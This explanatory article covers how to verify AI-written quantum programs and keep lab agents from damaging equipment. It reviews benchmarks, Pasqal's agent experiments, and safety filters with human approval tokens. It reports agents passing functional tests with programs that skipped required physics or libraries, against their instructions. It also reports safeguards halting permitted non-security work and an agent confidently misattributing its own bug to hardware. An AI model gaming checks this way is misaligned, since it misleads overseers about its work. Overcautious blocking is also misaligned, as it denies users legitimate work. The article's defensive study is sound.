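$$F = \left|\frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left(U_{\text{ref}}^{\dagger}\,U_{\text{gen}}\right)\right|^2$$

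The matrix with the dagger undoes the reference circuit. If the two circuits are the same, running one and then undoing the other changes nothing, and F is 1. A global phase, which no measurement can detect, does not affect F.

The pulse with the unit error has a process fidelity of about 6%, so this measure would reveal the error. But a correct program can score just as low. One of the examples in *QuanBench* is the GHZ state, an equal superposition of all qubits being 0 and all being 1. To prepare it on four qubits, a programmer can apply a gate to the first qubit and then either link the qubits in a chain or link the first to each of the others. Both methods produce the same state when the qubits all start at 0. However, the linking steps have the same effect on only 4 of the 16 basis states, so the process fidelity between the two methods is (4/16)², or about 6%.

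Guo, Wang and Zhao tested nine models, all since superseded, with five answers per task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, circuits that passed the tests had an average fidelity of 75%, compared with 32% for those that failed. For DeepSeek R1 the figures were 49% and 51%, so fidelity didn't distinguish correct circuits from incorrect ones. Some circuits with high fidelity failed because the model had added an unnecessary gate at the beginning or end. Low fidelity is therefore a reason to check a circuit more closely, but it doesn't prove that the circuit is wrong.

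Process fidelity is also of little use for a new experiment. Calculating it requires a correct circuit for comparison, and the matrix for a 30-qubit circuit has more than a billion billion entries.

### Retrying until the numbers match

Another approach is to let a model retry until its answer matches a trusted one. Baresi, Bianculli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* with a procedure named Q-SAGE. The model receives a description of a scientific problem and writes a quantum program to solve it. The software runs this program and a trusted classical solver, then compares the results. Unless they agree within a set tolerance, the model gets the error message or its wrong number back and tries again, up to ten attempts in total.

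Baresi and colleagues used five kinds of problem, with four versions of each and ten runs per version. They tested GPT-5.2, which did best, DeepSeek-V3.2, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. Newer models have since outperformed all of them. The table gives the average share of runs that reached a correct answer.

| Problem | First attempt | Within 5 attempts | Within 10 attempts |
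|---|---|---|---|
| MaxCut (splitting a network into two groups) | 25.3% | 80.3% | 90.5% |
| Ising model (interacting spins in a magnetic field) | 29.5% | 78.5% | 88% |
| Energy of a hydrogen molecule | 12.8% | 26.3% | 29% |
| Schwinger model (a simplified theory of particles and fields) | 0.5% | 5.5% | 9% |
| Fermi–Hubbard model (electrons moving through a crystal) | 0% | 0.5% | 2.8% |

Retrying helped a great deal with the two problems that translate fairly directly into quantum form, and most of the gain came within five attempts. It helped much less with the other three, which need more complicated translations.

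The types of failure matter more for someone who can't check the physics. The weaker models often failed visibly. DeepSeek-V3.2 kept adding explanations where the prompt allowed only code, and most of gpt-oss-120b's failures on the Ising model came from misusing the library. GPT-5.2 mostly wrote programs that ran. On the Fermi–Hubbard model they usually timed out, but on the other four problems its most common failure was a wrong number. For the hydrogen molecule, 39 of its 43 failed attempts gave wrong numbers. As models improve, then, a smaller share of their remaining mistakes is easy to notice.

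In half of the experiments, the model also saw the correct answer after a failed attempt, which made no significant difference. But in every experiment, the software used the correct answer to decide whether to ask for another attempt, so a request to try again indicated that the model's number was wrong. Because that signal is missing in a new experiment, the result doesn't support Baresi and colleagues' suggestion that developers may get correct programs without a known answer to check against.

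The loop also relied on expert knowledge to set the tolerance for each problem and to write a prompt that specified the physics and the library versions. For the most complex problems, the prompt could include step-by-step instructions. A laboratory could still use such a loop on a version of its experiment small enough to solve classically, and then enlarge the program. That would catch many unit and sign errors, though not mistakes that appear only at full size.

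### Reading the source

A matching number doesn't show how a program obtained it. When the model saw the expected answer in Q-SAGE, for instance, it could in principle have written a program that just printed that answer. Zhang and Chen (*ORBIT-Q*, 2026) therefore had the source code read as well as tested. Their benchmark has 12 research-level tasks, such as optimising a 512-qubit circuit or modelling an experiment in which measurements influence the next step. Each agent had 30 minutes per task and had to use a particular quantum library.

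Zhang and Chen checked the programs in three tiers:

1. A functional test runs the program and checks its numerical results. Simple automatic rules also check, for example, that it imports the required library.
2. GPT-5.5 reads the source and answers a fixed list of questions, including whether the program follows the described physics and whether it exploits a weakness in the test.
3. A human expert decides the ambiguous cases.

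The next table counts all 96 runs by outcome, using Zhang and Chen's notes on each run. GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, and the other three models ran in Claude Code. Newer models have since replaced all four.

| Library | Model | Valid | Rejected after reading the source | No working program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorCircuit-NG | GPT-5.5 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| TensorCircuit-NG | GPT-5.5 with a performance checklist | 10 | 2 | 0 |
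| TensorCircuit-NG | Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| TensorCircuit-NG | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| TensorCircuit-NG | GLM-5.2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| PennyLane | GPT-5.5 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| TorchQuantum | GPT-5.5 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| MindQuantum | GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **58** | **24** | **14** |

Reading the source code ruled out 24 (29%) of the 82 programs that ran to completion. At least 14 of these had passed the functional test, according to the notes. The gap between running and valid programs was largest for TorchQuantum, where the agent delivered a running program for all 12 tasks but only four were valid.

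Some of these 24 programs would not have misled a physicist. In about 13, the main complaint was that the agent had bypassed the required library and written its own simulation. Such a program may compute the right number, but it could be useless to someone who wants to move the circuit to real hardware, because the code may not contain the circuit. The other 11 or so did something different from what the task described. One GLM-5.2 program left out the required starting state and still passed the functional test. A TorchQuantum program meant to model measurement and feedback left out the feedback and the extra qubit needed for it.

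The agents' instructions had explicitly forbidden this, along with invented results, substitute calculations and programs aimed only at the visible checks. Zhang and Chen found that agents sometimes tried the library's own functions first and used a workaround when those were missing or too slow. Agents may therefore make more substitutions when a library has few functions, which is a concern for laboratories whose control software has few users.

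The comparison between libraries needs some caution because Zhang and Chen wrote TensorCircuit-NG, the library that performed best, and because each combination of agent, library and task appears only once. Claude Opus 4.8's cybersecurity safeguards caused two of its three failures by stopping work on tasks that didn't involve security.

The second tier is the most relevant to someone without an expert, since anyone can ask a model to read code. GPT-5.5 and the automatic rules made 19 of the 24 rejections, and human reviewers made the other five. GPT-5.5 had written all five programs that the reviewers rejected, but this is only weak evidence that it is lenient with its own code, because it wrote 60 of the 96 programs. The experts looked only at ambiguous cases, so they wouldn't have seen a faulty program that GPT-5.5 had confidently approved. GPT-5.5 also had a precise task description from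 specialists to compare the code with, whereas a newcomer may have only the specification that the agent wrote.

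## Three experiments on neutral-atom processors

The agent in the study by Dalyac and colleagues, published in July 2026, ran three experiments on two of Pasqal's quantum processors. The first went smoothly. The two silent errors that a physicist had to find occurred in the second and third.

Three of the four people who wrote the study work for Pasqal, which makes the processors. The fourth, Christophe Jurczak, is managing partner of Quantonation, one of Pasqal's investors, and Geekweek Interia's *Sztuczna inteligencja sama pisze i uruchamia kod na komputerze kwantowym* also describes him as a co-founder of Pasqal. *France's Pasqal is public, with $360M* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pasqal's shares began trading on Nasdaq a month after the study came out, at a valuation of about 100 times the company's revenue. Everyone involved gains if more people believe they can use these machines,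 so the successes deserve more caution than the failures, which the team had less reason to publish.

### Six skills and one shared file

Dalyac and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, but they don't say which model did which part of the work. The agent had six skills, which all worked from the same specification file.

| Skill | What the agent does with it |
|---|---|
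| `paper_to_spec` | Turns a paper, a patent or a plain request into the specification |
| `spec_to_sequence` | Turns the specification into Pulser code, which every later stage reuses |
| `validate_emu` | Emulates the experiment without noise and then with it, as a first screening |
| `noise_emulate` | Runs a more detailed noisy emulation on local graphics processors |
| `qpu_submit` | Runs a short calibration if needed, then sends the job to the machine |
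| `harvest_and_analyze` | Fetches the data, computes the observables and compares them with both emulations |

Emulation always comes before the hardware run, so the researcher can compare the noiseless and noisy results to see whether the signal should survive on a real machine. If the signal disappears in the noisy emulation, the researcher can skip the hardware run.

The emulator has practical limits. It stores the quantum state in a compressed form called a matrix product state, which suits chains and rings but requires a lot of computation for wide two-dimensional arrays. In the second experiment, the published noise band covers the 49-atom array but not the 100-atom one. The noisy emulation also depends on the noise figures the device supplies, and Jurczak sees room for improvement there, according to Quantonation's account of the work.

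The emulator and the processor can agree perfectly even when the agent has chosen the wrong observable, because it computes the same one for both. A wrong pulse can go undetected in the same way. This is the main weakness of comparing the two, and better noise figures would not remove it.

### A 2019 result on two newer machines

The first task tested whether the agent would notice that it had been asked for something the hardware could not do. In 2019, Keesling and others drove a chain of 51 atoms into ordered patterns in which every second, third or fourth atom was excited. Physicists call these phases Z2, Z3 and Z4. Dalyac and colleagues asked the agent for Z3, knowing that Pasqal's FC1 processor could reach only Z2.

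It did, and the reasoning is easy to follow. The blockade radius R_b is the distance at which the repulsion between two excited atoms equals the strength of the laser drive. Within that distance, the laser can hardly excite both. For atoms a distance *a* apart, with repulsion V(a) between neighbours,

$$\left(\frac{R_b}{a}\right)^6 = \frac{V(a)}{\Omega}$$

In the Z3 phase, an excited atom has to block its second neighbours as well as its first, which requires a blockade radius between about 2.16 and 2.43 times the atom spacing (R_b/a). At FC1's minimum spacing of 5 µm, the repulsion between neighbours is about 8.8 MHz. The drive must be weaker than this by a factor of at least 2.16 to the sixth power, or about 100, which limits it to 0.087 MHz. At that drive, a single cycle between the atom's two states takes 11.5 µs, but FC1 allows only 6 µs for the whole sequence. Z2 works at the full drive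 of 2 MHz, where R_b/a is 1.28.

The published verdict appears to get one detail wrong. It also lists the interaction time between nearest neighbours as too long to fit into the sequence, but by the study's own figures that time is about 0.1 µs, which fits easily. The time for second neighbours is about 7 µs, so the sentence was probably meant to refer to them. The conclusion still holds, but four specialists published the sentence with this apparent error.

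The prompt also included an instruction to document anything in the 2019 protocol that FC1 couldn't reproduce faithfully, so the agent was already looking for limits. The test would have been harder without that instruction.

The researchers then redirected the agent to Z2. In the noisy emulation, 80% of the signal remained and the measure of order was 71% of its ideal value. The researchers suggested closing the chain into a ring, which removes the ends and makes room for more atoms, and also using Pasqal's SA1 processor in Saudi Arabia. The agent worked out a ring of 56 atoms for FC1 and one of 96 for SA1, and ran both.

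The result was the correlation G(r), the observable that can tell an alternating pattern from chance. In a perfect ring its size would be the same at every distance. In a real one the pattern breaks up into patches, and the correlation shrinks with distance roughly as

$$|G(r)| \propto e^{-r/\xi}$$

where ξ, the correlation length, gives the typical size of a patch. Dalyac and colleagues found 4.2 sites on both processors, compared with 3.9 in 2019. The three curves agreed within statistical error at all 20 distances.

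This reproduces only one curve from the 2019 experiment. Keesling and others studied the Kibble–Zurek mechanism, which links the size of the patches to how slowly the laser ramps through the transition. Dalyac and colleagues report the correlations in the final ordered state but no new measurement of how they depend on the ramp.

The agent got jobs running in less than an hour, with three messages from the researchers. When the processor was paused and several jobs failed, it recovered without help. The researchers came up with the ideas that improved the experiment, the ring and the second machine. Someone without their knowledge would probably have got a plainer version of the same result, and could have checked it against the published curve.

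### The right density and the wrong pattern

The second experiment had no earlier hardware result to match. It was based on a 2023 theory paper by S. Guo and others (not the Guo who led the 90-day deployment in Beijing) about atoms on a triangular lattice. Three atoms in a triangle are all neighbours of one another, so they can't alternate between excited and unexcited, and physicists call such a system frustrated. The theory predicts three ordered phases, with one third, one half or two thirds of the atoms excited.

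Dalyac and colleagues asked the agent to judge which phases FC1 could prepare. Each phase requires a certain ratio of detuning to drive. FC1's detuning cannot exceed 10 MHz, so a higher ratio requires a weaker drive and a slower ramp. If the ramp takes too long, noise destroys the quantum state before the ramp finishes.

| Share of atoms excited | Detuning ÷ drive | Strongest possible drive | Agent's verdict |
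|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.22 | 2 MHz (the full drive) | Feasible |
| 1/2 | 9.5 | about 1 MHz | Marginal |
| 2/3 | 17.8 | about 0.6 MHz | Infeasible |

The researchers found this convincing. The first problem was the agent's choice of observables. The theory paper describes four, and the agent kept two, the structure factor and the mean magnetisation. The mean magnetisation depends only on the share of excited atoms, which can't identify a pattern on this lattice or on a ring.

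Nine atoms are enough to show the problem. A triangular lattice divides into three sublattices, A, B and C, so that no atom has a neighbour on its own sublattice. In the phase where one third of the atoms are excited, all the excited atoms are on the same sublattice. The diagram shows the sublattices, then an ordered arrangement, then one that isn't ordered (1 marks an excited atom).

```
 Sublattices      Ordered       Not ordered

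    B C A          0 0 1           1 0 0
   C A B          0 1 0           0 0 0
  A B C          1 0 0           1 0 1
```

Both arrangements have three excited atoms out of nine, so the density is 1/3 in each. In neither are two excited atoms next to each other, so the blockade doesn't rule out the second one. The observable that separates them is the staggered magnetisation,

$$m = \frac{3}{N}\sum_{j} n_j\, e^{i\mathbf{Q}\cdot\mathbf{r}_j}$$

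where N is the number of atoms and n is 1 for an excited atom. The exponential looks forbidding, but it only gives each sublattice its own direction, like three arrows 120° apart. In the ordered case the three excitations contribute arrows that all point the same way, so |m| = (3/9) × 3 = 1. In the other case there is one arrow in each direction, they cancel, and |m| = 0.

The program also has to take the size of m in each shot before averaging, because the phase can settle on A, B or C, and the choice may differ from shot to shot. If the program averages m first, the arrows cancel between shots and a perfectly ordered system gives zero. Both versions run, and their code differs by little more than the position of an absolute value.

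The agent had also overlooked the effect of the array's size. If each atom were excited at random with a probability of one third, the average |m| would be about 0.18 with 49 atoms and 0.13 with 100. Real order should persist as the array grows, while the contribution from chance shrinks, so a modest value in one small array is weak evidence of order.

With guidance on both points, the agent identified the staggered magnetisation and designed runs with 49 and 100 atoms. All four corners of these arrays belong to the same sublattice, so the edges favour one version of the pattern instead of disturbing it. The predicted plateau appears in the data at roughly half the theoretical height. Dalyac and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the small arrays, the speed of the ramp and hardware noise, and the noisy emulation agrees with the data.

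The whole experiment took 43 exchanges. The paper doesn't report how many of these dealt with the observable, so we can't tell how much effort that one mistake took to correct.

The failure was also less complete than their summary suggests. They write that the agent picked whatever was easiest to compute, but they accept that the structure factor, which the agent kept, is a suitable measure of the pattern. At the right wavelength, the structure factor is essentially the average of |m|². A physicist might have found the order in the agent's original output. Someone without a physicist's training could easily have looked at the density, seen it settle near one third as the theory predicts, and taken this as proof.

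### A labelling bug that looked like physics

The third task came from a Pasqal patent on graph colouring. The problem is to colour the points of a network with as few colours as possible while giving connected points different colours. Loïc Henriet, one of the researchers on the study, is one of the patent's inventors, so the agent had a highly qualified supervisor.

Rydberg atoms suit this problem because the blockade enforces the rule that connected points can't share a colour. If the program places connected points within the blockade radius of each other, no two connected atoms should be excited in the same shot. A group with no connected pairs is called an independent set, and all its atoms can have the same colour. The patent's method colours that group, removes its atoms and repeats with the rest until none are left.

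FC1 can't remove atoms during a run, so the agent submitted each round as a new job with only the remaining atoms. It kept all the rounds in one open batch to avoid queuing again. It followed the three best partial colourings at a time, with 200 shots per round for each, and repaired any shot that broke the rule. While working on this with the researchers, it found in the documentation that the cloud service rejects jobs with too few of their sites filled, and worked around this limit.

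On 75 random networks of 15 to 80 points, the method used an average of 0.84 more colours than a classical algorithm, and never more than two extra. It matched the classical result on all ten networks with 20 points. On networks with 80 points, it used an average of 1.44 extra colours, while the classical algorithm used four or five in total.

We can learn little from these figures about what the quantum processor contributed. Dalyac and colleagues report no control run with random strings in place of the processor's output, and the repair step and the search could have produced decent colourings from poor data. The classical algorithm, DSATUR, is a quick heuristic in its usual form. If they used that form, the true minimum number of colours could sometimes be lower than DSATUR's result, and the gap larger.

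At one point, far too many shots broke the blockade rule. The agent confidently blamed the hardware and diagnosed "leakage", meaning that atoms inside the blockade radius were both becoming excited. This does happen on real machines, but the actual cause was an error in the workflow. The atoms' coordinates were in a different order from the measured digits, so the analysis assigned results to the wrong atoms.

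Four atoms in a line reproduce the bug. Each is connected to the next, so atoms 1 and 3 may share a colour but atoms 1 and 2 may not. Suppose a shot excites atoms 1 and 3, and the machine returns 1010. If the program assigns the digits in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, the third digit goes to atom 2, and the program reads the valid set {1, 3} as the connected pair {1, 2}.

| Atoms excited | Digits | Atoms according to the program | Apparent violation? |
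|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1010 | 1 and 2 | Yes |
| 1 and 4 | 1001 | 1 and 4 | No |
| 2 and 4 | 0101 | 3 and 4 | Yes |

Two of the three valid pairs now look like violations. Shots with one excited atom or none never look like violations, and the number of excited atoms is always right. The data therefore look as if they came from a working machine with an imperfect blockade.

The agent could have tested its explanation by checking how far apart the violating atoms were. The repulsion weakens quickly with distance, so real leakage should occur mostly between atoms near the edge of the blockade radius and very rarely between closer ones, while a labelling error produces violations at all distances. The agent didn't check this, and an expert found the bug by tracing the raw digits back to the atoms.

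The repair step might have hidden the bug from someone who looked only at the final colourings, because it fixes shots that break the rule, whatever the reason. The program would probably still have produced valid colourings, but with a few more colours than necessary.

### One check for both failures

Dalyac and colleagues write that only domain expertise could have revealed the wrong observable. That may be true for a person reading the plots, but a program can test whether the result depends on which atom is which by shuffling the digits of each shot at random among the atoms and repeating the analysis. This test applies to both failures, because the density does not depend on the atoms' identities and the labelling bug mixes them up.

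In the second experiment, shuffling the labels would have left the density unchanged, so the density contains no information about the pattern. Shuffling would have reduced the staggered magnetisation of a perfectly ordered 49-atom array from 1 to about 0.18. In the four-atom version of the colouring problem, correct labels give no violations, and shuffling them makes half of the valid pairs look connected. With the faulty order, two thirds already look connected, and shuffling does not increase that share. If a program's labels do no better than random ones, they no longer match the atoms.

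Other checks would have caught one failure or neither.

| Automatic check | Density used to identify a pattern | Digits assigned to the wrong atoms |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs and respects the device's limits | Misses it | Misses it |
| Hardware data agree with the emulation | Misses it, because the densities agree | May show a discrepancy, but not its cause |
| The specification includes every observable in the source paper | Catches it, since two of four are missing | Misses it |
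| Shuffle the digits and repeat the analysis | Catches it | Catches it |
| Run a small test array with a known, uneven outcome | Misses it | Catches it |

For the last check, a programmer could place atoms 1 and 2 close together and atoms 3 and 4 far from everything. A pulse that fully excites a lone atom should give a 1 for atoms 3 and 4 in almost every shot, but never for both atoms 1 and 2 in the same shot. If the digits are in the wrong order, atom 2 will appear excited in almost every shot and atom 3 won't. This test uses the real machine and the real analysis code, so it doesn't depend on the programmer being right about the order of the digits.

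Shuffling also misses some errors. It would not catch a program that swaps two atoms out of 80, because the effect would be too small. It would also accept an observable that depends on position but measures the wrong thing. For instance, the share of neighbouring pairs in which both atoms are excited rises after shuffling because the blockade no longer holds, so it passes the test without showing whether the array has any long-range order. When a check does fail, a person or a model still has to work out that the staggered magnetisation is the right replacement.

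Checks are also easy to design once the mistakes are known. Nobody has shown that a general set of tests written beforehand would have included these checks.

### A survey that nobody checked by hand

A second agent searched for theory papers on arrays of Rydberg atoms, found 633, and judged whether Pasqal's public processors could run what they propose. It couldn't classify 107 of them. It marked 258 of the other 526 as feasible, which is 49% of those it classified and 41% of the total.

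The agent applied five rules: a proposal must need no more than 100 atoms, control all atoms together, use the right type of interaction, make no measurements partway through, and read out only whether each atom is excited. None of these rules covers pulse length or detuning range, the limits that ruled out Z3 in the first experiment and the two-thirds phase in the second, so the true number of feasible papers may well be smaller.

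For each paper, the agent stored its reasons and pointed to the relevant passages so a person could audit the result. Dalyac and colleagues do not report how often the agent's classifications were right, but they call the calculations back-of-the-envelope and warn that each protocol would still need adapting.

### Is interpretation "irreducibly human"?

Dalyac and colleagues conclude that forming hypotheses, evaluating results critically and interpreting data remain "irreducibly human". Their best evidence is that the agent failed at these tasks while doing well at almost everything else. The Quantum Insider's *OpenAI Says AI Agents May Make Great Quantum Lab Assistants* describes a similar result from another group, whose agent calibrated qubits but occasionally needed an experienced researcher when signals were weak or noisy.

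But three experiments can't give a failure rate. One team chose them to be increasingly difficult and ran them on its own machines, so they weren't a random sample of what people ask for. Even in a random sample, two failures out of three would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 99% (at 95% confidence). The count also includes only the failures the team noticed.

"Irreducibly" is a stronger word than any such count could support. Two models needed help in mid-2026, but that doesn't tell us what later models will need. There is reason to expect less help over time, because the study's workflow keeps the researchers' advice for future experiments. An agent that has learned to check the order of the digits may not need a physicist to find that bug again, though it could still make a mistake that nobody has corrected before.

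People can also do part of the interpretation in advance. In Beijing, Guo and colleagues gave their agent written criteria for accepting each measurement, and it refers cases outside its procedures to an experimentalist. An expert still makes the judgement, but only once for a whole class of results. This works for routine calibration, where the same measurement is repeated every few days, but it is harder for a new phase of matter because no one has yet settled what a good result looks like.

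Press coverage has added little independent assessment. *Nature* reported on the work in August 2026, and *AI智能体能自主生成并运行量子计算代码* (张, 2026) summarises that report for Chinese readers. The only outside researcher named there is Nouhaila Innan of New York University Abu Dhabi. Her group adapted an open model to write quantum code and says this has cut some four-day jobs to one day, though the model can't yet run the code by itself. This supports the claim that such tools save time, but it doesn't assess Pasqal's results.

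Jurczak told reporters that he can now do this work alone from his couch in Dallas, according to Geekweek Interia. But three Pasqal researchers co-authored the study with him, and one of them had helped invent the method used in the third experiment. Dalyac and colleagues didn't test what happens when someone works without such collaborators. Others could test this, since the team used ordinary cloud accounts that outside customers can also get.

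## Keeping faulty code from damaging the apparatus

The agent in the Pasqal experiments could only submit jobs to a cloud service. In a laboratory, an agent may control lasers, voltages and valves directly, so a mistake in its code can break something. Whether code is safe for the device is a separate question from whether it is correct. The pulse with the unit error gives a wrong result but does not harm the laser, while a program that does exactly what the user asked can destroy a sample if the requested voltage is more than the sample can take.

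The usual safeguards are designed for an honest agent that makes mistakes. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, describe practice at the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility in Illinois. They recommend treating the agent as a fallible operator and never relying on it to enforce its own limits.

### What a wrong command can cost

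*APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's tasks by whether a wrong action would do no harm, waste computing time, waste instrument time or damage equipment. A wrong answer to a physics question does no immediate harm. A motor in the wrong position wastes minutes to hours, and a motor that runs past its limit may need repair.

Agents have already wasted instrument time. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), an agent running a chemistry experiment requested an acquisition time of 1.64 from a spectrometer that accepts only 0.4, 0.8, 1.6, 3.2 and 6.4. The spectrometer rejected the value, and the run produced no measurement. An older monitoring process had meanwhile queued a second run with the same error, so the agent stopped the series.

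Wrong settings can also be expensive. Human operators at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory fired a prototype laser called Beamlet at its highest power yet with incorrect parameters and bad timing. Tatterson, in *Shattered Beamlet Lens Blamed on Timing Error*, reports that the shot shattered a lens 61 cm across and damaged a second, at a cost of $70,000.

### Limits in the instrument driver

A driver is software that translates a request such as "set the voltage to 1" into commands for a particular device. Many drivers reject values the device can't handle. In a tutorial for QCoDeS, an open-source Python library for laboratory instruments, a dummy voltage source accepts values from −800 to 400. The user then narrows the range to −500 to 300, as one might for a delicate sample, and the driver rejects 350, although the source could produce it.

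The speed of a change can matter as much as its size. According to the documentation of qcodespp, a related library, setting a sensitive gate voltage in one jump could damage the sample. A separate command makes the change in 101 small steps over about three seconds, but the agent has to call it. Microsoft's QCoDeS code has a more dependable option, a maximum step size that the driver applies to every change. With steps of at most 0.01 V and a wait of 0.05 s between them, the voltage can't change faster than 0.2 V per second, however large a change the agent requests.

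A laboratory could instead write the limits into the agent's instructions, but this works less well. Tripathi and colleagues gave four models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini, all since superseded) 50 deliberately difficult situations in which the right response was to refuse a motor command. With the rules only in the prompt, the models sent an unsafe command to a simulated controller in 15 of the 200 trials. Most were single moves that were too large or targets out of range. When ordinary code enforced the same rules, no unsafe command reached the controller. The 15 failures don't measure how often an agent would break a limit in routine work, but they show that instructions alone won't always prevent it.

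Someone still has to choose the limits, and *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) recommends setting them at levels the equipment can sustain, not at its absolute maximum. The system it describes also rejects any request that leaves out a required setting, instead of filling in a default.

In August 2026, Anthropic previewed the Model Hardware Standard, a common driver format that lists what an agent can adjust on a device and which safety limits the driver will enforce. Users supply much of this information in plain language. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a common driver can't work out accurate limits or guarantee that the user's list is complete. A newcomer who doesn't know what voltage destroys a sample can't enter the right limit. An expert needs to set the limits, but only once per device or sample, and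 they then apply to every program the agent writes.

### A dry run that lists every operation

A limit in the driver takes effect only when the program reaches the forbidden value, which may be hours into an experiment. A dry run goes through the whole program beforehand without touching the hardware. Bluesky's *Simulation and Error Checking* describes two such tools in a widely used control library. One prints each step of a planned measurement, such as "motor -> 1.0" followed by a reading, and the other compares the steps with the devices' limits. If a motor is limited to positions between −1000 and 1000 and a plan would send it from −3000 to 3000, the check fails before anything moves.

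Dry runs are simplest when the agent can only choose from prepared commands. In the diamond-sensing laboratory described in *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues, 2026), the agent requests a measurement, and ordinary software checks the request and runs it. The system in *PUDA* (2026) lets the agent pick a command and its settings but not rewrite the code that moves the hardware. Both arrangements give the agent fewer ways to make a mistake, but they also limit it to what somebody has already programmed.

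The trapped-ion system from Duke and the University of Maryland, published in June 2026, allows the agent to write new hardware code and checks each script before it runs. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* describes the procedure. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, connects only to a program called the safety filter, which handles each script as follows:

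1. The filter screens the text of the script for forbidden kinds of code.
2. A simulator on a separate computer runs the script with software models in place of the instruments. It records every operation that the script would perform on the hardware, line by line.
3. The filter compares each operation with the limits that the operator has set for that particular device. These cover the frequency, amplitude and phase of signal generators, output voltages and switching pulses.
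4. If everything is within limits, the filter issues a token, a permission that works once and only for that exact request. If a value is too high or too low, the filter blocks the script. If the script uses a device for which the operator has set no limits, the filter blocks it and refers it to a person.

No language model takes part in the decision, so the same script and the same limits should always lead to the same verdict.

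People may be tempted to switch off a filter that keeps blocking good code, so the researchers tested this one at Maryland with 631 realistic calibration scripts, covering laser cooling, spectroscopy and standard qubit measurements. The filter approved all of them. The tests did not involve experiments on ions. If the scripts had been a random sample of what a laboratory runs, the true rate of false rejections would very probably be below 0.5%. The researchers attribute the result to the filter's fixed rules, but fixed rules can also reject good code, for example when the simulator lacks a feature that the real device has. The result therefore also depends on how well the simulator and limits suited these scripts, and another laboratory would have to repeat the test with its own simulator, limits and scripts.

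The result also doesn't measure how many harmful scripts the filter would let through, and the researchers acknowledge that its checks are not complete.

Limits on single devices can also fail to prevent a harmful combination. Several signal channels may feed the same laser beam and together deliver too much power, even if each is at an acceptable level. The operator has to write a separate limit for the total. The Beamlet accident was similar in that part of the error was in the timing.

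### Why the simulation follows only one branch

A simulator contains no ions, so it has to make up the result of every measurement. Duke's simulator always returns a count of zero photons, as if the ion were dark. When a program measures an ion and then applies pulse A if the ion is bright or pulse B if it is dark, the dry run lists only pulse B, so the filter never checks pulse A against the limits.

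Simulating both branches would be easy for one measurement, but each further measurement can double the number of possible paths. A program with 20 two-outcome measurements can have up to 2²⁰ paths, which is more than a million. A program may also repeat a step until the ion turns bright, so that the number of repetitions depends on the results. No general method can establish in advance that every such loop will end.

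The researchers therefore rely on automatic approval only for programs whose hardware operations don't depend on measurements made during the run, and the filter rejects scripts it recognises as breaking this rule. Ordinary calibration scans are unaffected because every setting is fixed before the first measurement. The agent can also read the data after a run and submit a new script, which gets its own dry run. But it can't get automatic approval for a program that measures a qubit and immediately resets it according to the result. Bluesky has the same restriction because its tool can't summarise a plan whose steps depend on earlier readings.

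A limit in the driver or the device covers both branches because it checks each value as the program sends it, so driver limits are worth keeping even where every program goes through a dry run.

### Asking a person first

Some actions are within limits but hard to undo. A radio-frequency voltage holds the ions in their trap, and switching it off loses all of them. Voltage limits wouldn't prevent this, because zero is an ordinary value, so the Duke and Maryland system requires a token from a human operator. The operator can issue a token for one use or several, and revoke it later. The system also requires a token for instruments that the simulator doesn't cover, such as the waveform generator that the agent used to compensate the magnetic field.

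Other laboratories also require approval for some of an agent's actions. The agent in *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) may read anything on its own but needs the user's approval for every change. *EAA* (2026), a system for characterising materials, by default requires approval for tools that run Python or shell code.

*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes instrMCP, software that connects an agent to laboratory instruments through a shared notebook. Its three modes let the user choose how much approval to require.

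| Mode | What the agent may do | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Read instrument settings, stored data and the notebook | Not needed |
| Unsafe | Also edit and run notebook code, which can change settings and start measurements | The experimenter approves each action in a dialog |
| Dangerous | The same as in unsafe mode | The software approves everything automatically |

The modes are named for what the agent is allowed to do, so "unsafe" is the mode in which a person checks each change. Cai and colleagues intend the "dangerous" mode for simulations and for settings whose effects are already well known. They used it to test agents on virtual instruments, where a mistake could not break anything.

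The ask-first mode protects the apparatus only if the person approving the code can judge it. A physicist may notice that a voltage is ten times too high, but someone who can't read the code has no way to check what they are approving. One approval may also cover a block of code that changes many settings. Cai and colleagues exclude temperature ramps and cooldowns of a cryostat, the refrigerator that keeps samples near absolute zero, because these would need safety interlocks as well as consent. These processes can go wrong hours after someone has approved them.

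Laboratories had safeguards for long unattended runs before they used agents. *Automation in quantum logic experiments with cold molecular ions* (2025) describes timers that intervene when a routine takes longer than expected and a controlled shutdown after repeated failures. An operator can interrupt at any time, and backup power keeps the vacuum pumps running. *Big Brains, Tiny Board* (2026), about an agent that monitors fruit flies, adds an external signal that alerts a person when the system stops communicating.

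### Equipment the agent cannot reach

The surest protection is to give the agent no way to operate a hazardous device, and the Duke laboratory does this in two ways. The simulation includes a valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber, but the operator has marked it as forbidden, so the filter rejects any script that uses it. The oven that supplies atoms to the trap runs from a separate power supply that the agent has no connection to, so its safety doesn't depend on the filter.

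Du and colleagues suggest a more flexible version for large facilities. A gateway between the agent and the control system lets the agent read a chosen list of values and change only those that the job requires. The gateway works the same way whichever model or harness the laboratory uses. They also recommend a lock that allows only one user or program to operate an instrument at a time, since commands that are sensible on their own can conflict.

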